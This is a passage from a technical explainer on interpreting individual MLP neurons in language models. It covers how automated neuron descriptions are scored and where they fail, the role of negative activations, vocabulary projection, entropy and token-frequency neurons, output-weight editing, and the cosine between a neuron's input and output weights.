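They did find a few directions with a stable meaning. For each coordinate, they sorted the sentences into five groups by value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs in any one corpus, but of only 1.9% in all four.

We can't apply these percentages to MLP neurons, because each MLP neuron has its own activation function, which makes it more likely to have a separate role, whereas a coordinate of BERT's final vector has none. But the method has the same weakness for MLP neurons, because top examples from one corpus can't show whether a pattern belongs to the neuron or to the corpus. The remedy is to repeat the analysis on several corpora and describe random directions as a control. Choi and colleagues took their excerpts from both chats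 and web pages, since the model had been exposed to both kinds of text. This makes them less likely to have missed a pattern, but it doesn't test whether a description found in one kind of text holds in the other.

### The strongest examples are only the extreme

Weak activations far outnumber the strong ones used to write a description, and their total can be larger. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens of a corpus and 1 on another 10,000. The strong activations add up to 1,000 and the weak ones to 10,000, so most of what the neuron adds to the residual stream comes from tokens that no annotator sees.

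Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their descriptions to investigate the model's behaviour. The neurons that contributed most to an answer sometimes had activations well below their own maximum, where the descriptions might not apply. For example, some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text unrelated to it.

Scoring doesn't expose the gap, because the test excerpts have the same bias towards strong activations. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues used the 20 held-out excerpts that activated it most strongly and only five random ones. They note that the same pipeline could describe excerpts from lower in the activation range, but leave this to future work. An explainer that sees the whole range might write a longer and vaguer description, but its score would at least measure how well the description fits the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

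### Descriptions cover too much and too little

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores (at least 0.8). They read each description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

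To test the first half of the claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

Precision and recall here measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, rather than how well the neuron serves as a detector. Precision, the share of phrases covered by the description that activate the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating phrases that the description covers, averaged 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

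The recall test may be somewhat strict. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, and the test counts any activation above zero, including weak ones that a description of the strongest examples was not meant to cover. The same rule makes the precision test lenient, because even a barely active neuron counts as a success.

The descriptions could score at least 0.8 and still be this inaccurate because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test text. They used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. An overly broad description loses points only if the excerpts include something that it wrongly covers. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains such a phrase, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

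1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.005,

so 99.5% of the time the random excerpts won't reveal the mistake. Among the 300 descriptions, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score. All of them had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide all but a strong relation. Even so, a researcher who takes only the highest-scoring descriptions can't rely on the score to pick out the accurate ones.

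The research group EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall for the same reason. In its example, a unit activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but misses every "won't". Random text rarely contains the near misses that would distinguish these descriptions from the right one, so a good test has to include them deliberately. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces five other ways of scoring descriptions. It studies the features of sparse autoencoders, which are learned combinations of a model's activations, but researchers can score descriptions of neurons in the same way.

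Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the neurons carry the concept in their description. Given "The year after 2000 is", GPT-2 XL answers 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, inserting their activations from this prompt into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers built two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the activations of the top K%.

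On most tasks, though not those involving numbers, replacing the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to the concept changed the answer no more often than replacing random neurons. Ranking neurons by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The layer therefore did carry the concept, but the descriptions usually failed to identify the neurons responsible.

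The researchers found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. Descriptions of neurons' inputs may still be correct, but they aren't enough on their own for choosing which neurons to edit.

### What negative values contribute

Listing only a neuron's strongest positive activations means treating everything at or below zero as "off", which is correct for ReLU but not for GELU or Swish. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004, so two inputs on which the neuron looks inactive can still lead to different outputs.

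Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models make use of this. A pre-activation is the input to the activation function, which is w_in·x + b in an ordinary neuron and w_gate·x in a gated one. For each neuron, they collected the pre-activations on a sample of Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured how far their distribution was from a normal distribution.

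The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the values would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for a neuron whose values follow a normal distribution, and about 0.54 for one whose rescaled values are −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Kong and colleagues call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons. These neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to inputs that are close together.

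In Pythia-1.4B, for example, one such neuron separates the word "for" from the word "the". In eight of the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separates most strongly, its pre-activation is negative for both inputs. A list of its strongest positive examples would not reveal this distinction.

To find out whether the negative values matter, Kong and colleagues took the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in each layer of three gated models and replaced their negative pre-activations with zero. Positive ones stayed as they were. In a gated neuron, this removes its whole contribution whenever the gate is closed. They used two controls:

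- The random control applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons.
- The perplexity-matched control applied it to neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, and to enough of them to raise the model's perplexity by the same amount. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer.

The two tests of grammar, BLiMP and TSE, are collections of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering many kinds of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs, mainly on subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negation. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

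| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein, 1% | Perplexity-matched | Random, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

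Llama's and Mistral's accuracy on TSE fell almost to chance. The perplexity-matched control makes this result convincing, because a model that was equally bad at predicting text in general kept its grammatical ability. Their accuracy on BLiMP dropped by only about 2 to 5 points, so the damage is concentrated in the constructions that TSE tests.

The evidence that these values matter for grammar in particular is stronger in Llama than in Qwen. On eight tests of science questions, common sense and reading comprehension, Llama lost about 4 points on average from the Wasserstein change and about 11 from the perplexity-matched control, whereas the Wasserstein change did more damage to its grammar. Qwen lost an average of about 2.0 points from the Wasserstein change and 1.7 from the control on the same tests. The Wasserstein change still damaged Qwen's grammar more than the control did, but its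 effects were much less specific to grammar than in Llama.

Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of negative outputs in Llama while keeping their size. Doing this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. This was more harmful than removing the negative values, so the sign itself matters to the later layers. Zeroing the same neurons' positive pre-activations did more harm than zeroing their negative ones. A description of positive activations is therefore useful, but it leaves out negative values that the model also uses.

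Choi and colleagues collect separate lists for a gated neuron's most positive and most negative activations. For one neuron, the most positive examples mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and the most negative mention places in the Pacific Northwest. These lists still miss most of what Kong and colleagues changed, because the small activations from closed gates rarely reach the top of either list. The GLUScope browser separates these cases by sorting examples by the signs of both terms.

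### What a description should have to predict

A description of the "stop" neuron could be "activates strongly on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', and stays near zero on 'stop' elsewhere", which is specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. Huang and colleagues note that over 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Readers might disagree about whether such a neuron should activate on "mozzarella", so no test could prove the description wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions than English.

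The description should then predict activations on text that was not used to write it. That text should include excerpts from each part of the neuron's activation range, including negative values, and near misses such as "please stop" and "can't stop". Precision and recall should be reported separately for each corpus, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. For a gated neuron, the description should also predict the signs of the gate and linear terms.

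Human judges could run such a test without depending on a simulator, but they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision paper, budgets about $2.20 to test one description on 180 inputs with three raters each. That is almost 50 times what Choi and colleagues spent per neuron, and the expected error in the estimated correlation is still 20% to 25%. Researchers could afford human judges for the few neurons on which an argument depends. They could also have judges test a sample of neurons to see how far to trust a cheaper automatic score for the rest.

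Even a description that passed would not show what the neuron does once it is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The same inputs would activate it whether it made a capital letter more likely at the next token or helped to count sentences.

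## What do a neuron's output weights say about its effect?

We can sometimes tell from the output weights which role the full-stop neuron has. If the neuron makes a capital letter more likely, its output weights should increase the logits of tokens that begin with a capital. Checking this takes a single matrix multiplication.

### From output weights to token scores

The final residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added to it. One term of that sum is a·w_out, where a is the neuron's activation. Without the final normalisation, the score of token t would be the dot product of this sum with the token's vector in W_U, written u_t. The score would then split into one share for each component, and the neuron's share would be

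a · (w_out·u_t).

Vocabulary projection computes w_out·u_t for every token t, as w_out·W_U. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call w_out·u_t the token's static score, because it doesn't depend on the input. They call the neuron's activation, a, the dynamic coefficient. The product of the two is only the neuron's direct effect, which leaves out the final normalisation and anything later layers do in response to the neuron's output.

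The model converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Take the two-dimensional neuron with w_out = (0.6, 0.8) and an invented vocabulary of five tokens that all start with the same score:

| Token | u_t | w_out·u_t | Probability at a = 0 | At a = 0.5 | At a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
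| coffee | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| chair | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| of | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

A list of the top tokens would suggest a neuron for hot drinks, which is a fair description at an activation of 0.5. But a gated neuron can easily reach −0.5, and at that activation the same weights mainly promote "of".

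In the row for "milk", the score rises by 0.4 at an activation of 0.5, but the probability falls because the scores for "tea" and "coffee" rise more. A positive static score therefore doesn't guarantee a higher probability, although Geva and colleagues describe it as if it did. Many researchers first subtract the average token vector from W_U, which changes every score by the same amount without changing the probabilities. This helps, but "milk" would still have a positive score of 0.32.

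The sizes of static scores are also hard to compare between neurons. If we double a gated neuron's w_in and halve its w_out, the neuron computes the same thing, but all its static scores are half as large. Using the cosine similarity between w_out and u_t avoids this problem.

### Neurons that promote a concept or a single word

To find out whether people could interpret the projections, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of GPT-2 small and of the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the earlier key-value study. Graduate students read the 30 tokens that each neuron's output weights promote most and noted every pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

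In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns because many tokens were word fragments and the annotators saw them all without context. Even so, most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no identified pattern, so a neuron whose top tokens nearly all fit one is not typical.

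Projecting a whole layer's output worked less well. Excluding common words and punctuation, only 12% of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern. The sum of thousands of contributions is harder to interpret than the individual contributions, which is a reason to project neurons one at a time.

Geva and colleagues then tested whether the lists predict an effect. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity rating of their tokens lowered the share only to 52.7%. The experiment is good evidence that these output weights can have the effect their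 tokens suggest. But an activation of 3 in every context is unusually high, and we can't infer from the experiment when the model normally uses these neurons.

A neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large that promotes the token " an" (with its leading space) provides evidence from the model's ordinary behaviour. The model must predict either " a" or " an" before it writes the noun. Given a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, it predicts " an" with 64% probability, and changing "apple" to "lemon" makes it predict " a" instead. Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restores 50% of the difference between the two tokens' scores, while copying the entire layer's activations restores 49%.

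The neuron's output weights have a far larger dot product with " an" than with ordinary tokens such as " any" and " had". On about ten million tokens of varied text, " an" is the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rises, until it is always the top prediction. The weights, the patching experiment and these statistics are all evidence that the neuron promotes " an".

A search for similar neurons also found one whose weights strongly favour " though". Its activation predicts that token much less reliably, because the weights favour " however" almost as much. Looking up the neuron that best matches a chosen token is therefore a poor way to learn what the neuron does unless we also check which other tokens it favours.

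### Sorting neurons by the shape of their effect

Reading a token list for every neuron would take far too long, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised each list with a few statistics. Let c_t be the cosine similarity between w_out and u_t, let μ be its average over all tokens, and let σ be its standard deviation. Then

variance = average of (c_t − μ)² = σ²

skew = average of (c_t − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (c_t − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

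Variance measures how much the neuron's effect differs between tokens. Skew is positive if the extreme values lie mostly above the average and negative if they lie mostly below it. Kurtosis is large when a few values are very far from the average, because raising the distances to the fourth power gives the largest ones most of the weight. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

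Here are three invented neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

| Cosines with the tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on 10 tokens, 0 on 990 | 0.0009 | 9.8 | 98 |
| −0.3 on 10 tokens, 0 on 990 | 0.0009 | −9.8 | 98 |
| 0.1 on 500 tokens, −0.1 on 500 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The first is what Gurnee and colleagues call a prediction neuron, which raises the scores of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of years. The second is a suppression neuron, such as one that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. The third is a partition neuron, which divides the vocabulary in two. One such neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, which favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

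The statistics identify the shape of the distribution but don't show whether the affected tokens are related. Ten unrelated tokens would give the same kurtosis as ten tokens for years, so a person or an automatic test still has to check which tokens they are.

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, then there is a sudden shift towards suppression neurons very near the end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end, so the pattern could have been an artefact of this sharing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same result.

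Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late layers both promote and suppress tokens, which modifies an earlier conclusion by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers work mainly by promotion. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, Geva and colleagues had compared cases where an MLP layer moved a token into first place for good with cases where a layer displaced the token in first place. They scored the token with each of the layer's ten strongest neurons. A token that took first place for good received an average score of 1.3 per neuron, and its largest score averaged 8.5. A displaced token received an average of only 0.1, which suggests that other tokens overtook it without the layer pushing it down. In the last two layers, however, they too saw strong negative scores for the leading token.

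Surprisingly, suppression neurons for years are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors together give a better estimate than any one of them could. This is a reasonable guess, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it, because any neuron that detects signs of an approaching year would be more active before years, whatever its effect on the output.

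The labels are safe to use for GPT-2 and Pythia because GELU never falls below −0.17, so a strongly active neuron always adds a positive multiple of w_out. A gated neuron with a positive skew, however, could suppress those tokens whenever it is strongly active.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with large weights should be useful enough to offset the penalty. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet Gurnee and colleagues found that its projection had the lowest variance of all, so it barely distinguishes between tokens. Since no MLP or attention layer comes after it, the neuron can only act on the final scores, and the projection suggests that it hardly affects them.

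The final normalisation, which vocabulary projection leaves out, explains this. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and normalisation divides it by its length, giving (1, 0). There are two tokens, "yes" with the vector (3, 0) and "no" with (1, 0). Their scores are 3 and 1, so "yes" has a probability of 0.88.

Now a neuron adds (0, 4). This vector's dot product with both token vectors is zero, so its projection is zero. But the stream is now (3, 4), which has length 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The scores fall to 1.8 and 0.6, and the model still predicts "yes", but with a lower probability of 0.77.

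Entropy, −Σ p·log p over all tokens, measures this kind of uncertainty. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and largest if all tokens are equally likely. In the example it rises from 0.37 to 0.54. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that work this way entropy neurons. When they fixed the GPT-2 medium neuron at larger and larger values, the entropy rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

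They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction to the first (cosine −0.886) and lowers the entropy. In the example, a neuron that added (0, −4) to (3, 4) would likewise undo the change. If the stream already points the opposite way along the entropy neuron's direction, the neuron's output makes the stream shorter, which might explain some cases in which a higher activation of that neuron lowered the entropy.

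In 2024, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Unlike the one in the example, a real unembedding matrix has no exactly invisible directions, so they used a singular value decomposition. This splits the stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly W_U amplifies it. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop almost to zero for roughly the last dozen. Six neurons in the last layer have large output weights but little effect on the token scores, and they write almost entirely into these nearly invisible directions.

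To show that such neurons act through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each one and compared two quantities:

- The total effect (TE) is the average size of the change in the model's loss.
- The direct effect (DE) is the same average when the normalisation keeps dividing by the number it used before the ablation.

The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is 1 − DE/TE. If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05, but by only 0.01 when the divisor is held fixed, the share is 0.8.

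For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the direct and total effects hardly differed. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. The indirect share of the total effect was largest for the neurons that write most into the nearly invisible directions, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Entropy neurons also appeared in GPT-2 medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but the mechanism matters more in some models than in others. The indirect share was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, and 30% to 40% for those of Pythia and Gemma.

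Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, the random removal of values during training, makes W_U more likely to leave some directions almost unused. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in dropout, and these directions were more pronounced in the version with dropout. This supports their explanation for these directions, but they didn't count entropy neurons in the two versions.

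Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses an entropy neuron to moderate its confidence on ordinary text, since holding a neuron at an artificial value can't show this. They capped the activation of one strong entropy neuron in GPT-2 small at its average. This made the loss slightly lower on tokens the model predicted correctly and much higher on some that it got confidently wrong, so the neuron's effect resembles a hedge. In a text containing the misspelling "Mesotheraphy", for example, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduces the loss from this mistake.

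The effect is clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. The model becomes very confident during the repeat because induction heads find the earlier copy and continue it. Holding the same neuron at or below its average from the first half cut the entropy during the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain. When they disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its level before the repeat, which shows that the induction heads also activate this neuron.

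### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model with no information about the next token can do reasonably well by predicting each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's output is closer to these overall frequencies when its entropy is higher. They then looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies.

The vector v_freq contains, for each token, the logarithm of its frequency in the training text minus the average of these logarithms over all tokens. For three tokens with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would be about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). Adding a multiple of this vector to the token scores favours common tokens or, if the multiple is negative, rare ones.

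To measure how much of a neuron's effect runs along v_freq, they mean-ablated the neuron and then put back the part of the change that lay in that direction:

corrected scores = s′ + [ (s − s′)·v_freq / |v_freq|² ] · v_freq.

Here s holds the normal scores and s′ the scores after ablation. If this correction removes most of the damage, the neuron was acting mainly through token frequency. Several neurons in the last layer fit this description, and Stolfo and colleagues call them token-frequency neurons. GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B have them too.

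One of these neurons, in Pythia-410M, writes against v_freq, which makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies, because on average the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. The output weights correctly show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses, but whether this brings the output closer to the token frequencies depends on what the model was already predicting.

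A list of the top tokens wouldn't reveal these neurons because their effect covers the whole vocabulary, but comparing the full projection's scores with log frequencies would show the trend. Entropy neurons are harder to find this way because their projection is nearly flat and their effect arises in a step the projection leaves out.

### Neurons that turn attention heads down

A neuron can also act on a later attention head and affect the prediction only through that head. To compute how much to attend to each earlier position, an attention head forms a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector at every position. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax to get its attention weights, which add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the stream.

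Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, a marker that carries no information about what follows. In GPT-2 medium, the median head adds 19.4 times less when it attends to this marker than when it attends to an average token, so a head can do almost nothing by attending to the marker.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that push heads into this state. Their score for a neuron and a head is

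h = w_out·W_Q·k_BOS,

where W_Q is the matrix that turns the stream into the head's query, k_BOS is the key of the first token, and w_out is scaled to length 1. A positive h means that the neuron, when active, pushes the query towards the first token's key.

Suppose an attention head's dot products are 1 with the first token and 3 with a noun, ignoring the scaling that models apply. Its attention weights are then 0.12 and 0.88. If a neuron adds 4 to the dot product with the first token, the dot products become 5 and 3 and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, so the head now contributes very little information about the noun.

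Gurnee and colleagues took the highest-scoring pair of a layer 4 neuron and a layer 5 head, and removed the neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone. Where the neuron's activation had been positive, the head attended less to the first token and its output became larger, as the score predicts. They give five further examples. But the score isn't sufficient, because it involves only one key. A neuron that raises the query's match with every key by the same amount would have a high h and no effect on attention.

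We read the output weights here as in vocabulary projection, except that we multiply w_out by the weights of a later attention head instead of W_U. The neuron's token list would not show its effect on that head.

### Early layers and unknown activations

Vocabulary projection applies the model's last step to a vector that a neuron may have written dozens of layers earlier. Later layers may use that vector for purposes unrelated to the next token. Geva and colleagues found readable concepts at every depth of GPT-2. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, so an early neuron that writes towards "coffee" might be adding detail about a word already in the text. The shortage of prediction neurons in the first half of the network is consistent with this explanation. An early neuron with a clear token list may still matter for those words, but we shouldn't call the list a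 prediction without testing it.

Like any analysis of the weights alone, the projection also doesn't show how often or how strongly the neuron activates, or whether a gated neuron's activation is positive or negative.

### What happens when researchers edit the output weights

If output weights determine a neuron's effect on tokens, changing them should change the model's prediction in a foreseeable way. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried this on passages that a model reproduces word for word or nearly so. They choose a token in the passage, find neurons that contribute to it, and change w_out so that those neurons suppress the token, leaving the reading weights the same. Because a gated neuron's activation can be negative, they must first run the model on the passage to know in which direction to change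 w_out.

Ideally an edit would change the projection for one token and leave all others alone. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so this is usually impossible. The edit that comes closest, in the sense of the smallest total squared error, is

Δw_out = δ · (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_t,

where W_U has one column per token and δ is the change they want in token t's static score. The change they actually get is c_t·δ, with

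c_t = u_tᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_t,

a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the vocabulary, c_t equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of tokens. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, that would be 768/50,257, or about 0.015. A typical token thus shares nearly all of its direction with other tokens, and a neuron can hardly write towards it without affecting them.

Hakimi and colleagues compensate by requesting a very large change, which multiplies the neuron's contribution to the token by 1 − 21·c_t. This reverses the contribution and makes it 3.2 times as strong when c_t = 0.2, but only shrinks it to 58% of its original size when c_t = 0.02. The results fit this calculation quite well. When they edited at a single position, all 28 passages with a median c_t below 0.05 remained recoverable (at least one of 21 attempts still reproduced the passage closely), compared with 43% of the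 256 passages with a median of at least 0.20.

Applying the edit at the positions where it works best made 634 passages much harder to recover from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Five changes to output weights per passage left 24% of the passages recoverable, and twenty left 2%. Setting the activations of selected neurons to zero was much less effective. This makes sense if many neurons promote the same token, because removing a few leaves the rest in place, whereas a reversed neuron counteracts the others.

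Most of the edits (84% to 91%) were in the last eight layers, where we expect direct projection to work best. But the method partly selects layers and neurons by their projections, so this is weak evidence that early layers matter less. On other texts that required the same tokens, five changes made 19% of the model's previously correct predictions wrong, and twenty changes made 53% wrong. On three other models, an older editing method suppressed more of the passages.

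The edits are good evidence that large changes along token directions in late layers have roughly the effect the projection predicts. They are weaker evidence about what the original weights did, because a neuron with almost any role would suppress a token if we added a large enough multiple of −u_t to its output weights.

### When later components push back

Even a correct projection can give the wrong idea of how much a neuron matters, because later components may counteract the neuron's effect. After ablating an important component, researchers have often noticed that others seem to compensate, which they call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated one before the ablation.

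Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. The core neuron in Llama-3-8B promotes tokens such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false".

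Many other neurons promoted or suppressed equally clear tokens but had no such role. Ahmad and colleagues had listed every neuron, attention output and similar direction whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens included words for truth or falsity. Outside the core, some of these had no measurable effect on the answer, and others pushed the model away from the correct one. One Llama neuron suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", and lowers the margin for the right answer on both true and false statements. Projecting onto the relevant words can therefore find candidates, but an intervention is needed to determine which of them matter.

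To study the compensation, they varied the core's activation along a scale they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. For most later components, the contribution to the margin was close to a straight line in this range:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ.

If own = 0 and γ = −2, the component lowers the margin by 2 in the normal model, has no effect when the core's signal is removed, and raises the margin by 2 when the signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. If the core adds 10 to the margin directly and the counterweight subtracts 2, the normal margin is 8. Removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls by 8 rather than 10. The counterweight follows the same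 rule throughout, although the smaller drop can look like something has repaired part of the damage.

Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. A component that switched on only after damage would not produce such a line. These results come from one task and from components chosen for their clear tokens, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

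The dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting the activation to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, a larger change than swapping in the partner's activation. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. A researcher who checks a projection by zero ablation could therefore reach opposite conclusions on the two statements.

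The weights partly predict the size of this interaction. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions that later components read. In each model, γ tended to be larger in magnitude when the match was closer (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Their measure has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish later components that oppose the core's effect from those that pass it on.

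## What does the cosine similarity of input and output weights measure?

The comparison that Ahmad and colleagues made between components also works within a single neuron, using its own reading and output weights.

### From the cosine to the change in the stream

An ordinary neuron with activation a adds a·w_out to the residual stream. To find how much of this lies along w_in, we take the dot product with w_in and divide by the length of w_in, written ‖w_in‖:

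a·(w_out·w_in) / ‖w_in‖ = a·‖w_out‖·cos(w_in, w_out).

The right-hand side follows from the definition of cosine similarity. The rest of what the neuron writes is perpendicular to w_in and has length |a|·‖w_out‖·√(1 − cos²).

The two-dimensional neuron from earlier has w_in = (1, 0), w_out = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2. Its output weights have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with w_in, so it moves the stream by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 along w_in and by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at right angles to it. This matches the vector (1.2, 1.6) that we computed directly.

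By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole write, here 1.44 + 2.56 = 4. The part along w_in, the direction the neuron reads, accounts for 1.44/4 = 36% of that total, and this share equals the square of the cosine. The other 64% is orthogonal to w_in.

| Cosine | Written along w_in, per unit of output | Written at right angles | Share of squared length along w_in |
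|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 90% |

At a cosine of 0.5, a neuron adds 0.5 along w_in and 0.87 at right angles to it for every unit it writes. The part along w_in is therefore a quarter of the squared length, not half. The two parts are equal at a cosine of about 0.71.

### Values near 1, 0 and −1

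Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the possible values with a neuron that detects "review" as the likely next token. If the cosine is near 1, the neuron adds more of the "review" direction (enrichment). If it is near 0, the neuron writes something unrelated to that direction (orthogonal output). If it is near −1, the neuron writes "minus review" (depletion). Their names assume that the activation is positive, which is a safe assumption for a strongly active ReLU or GELU neuron.

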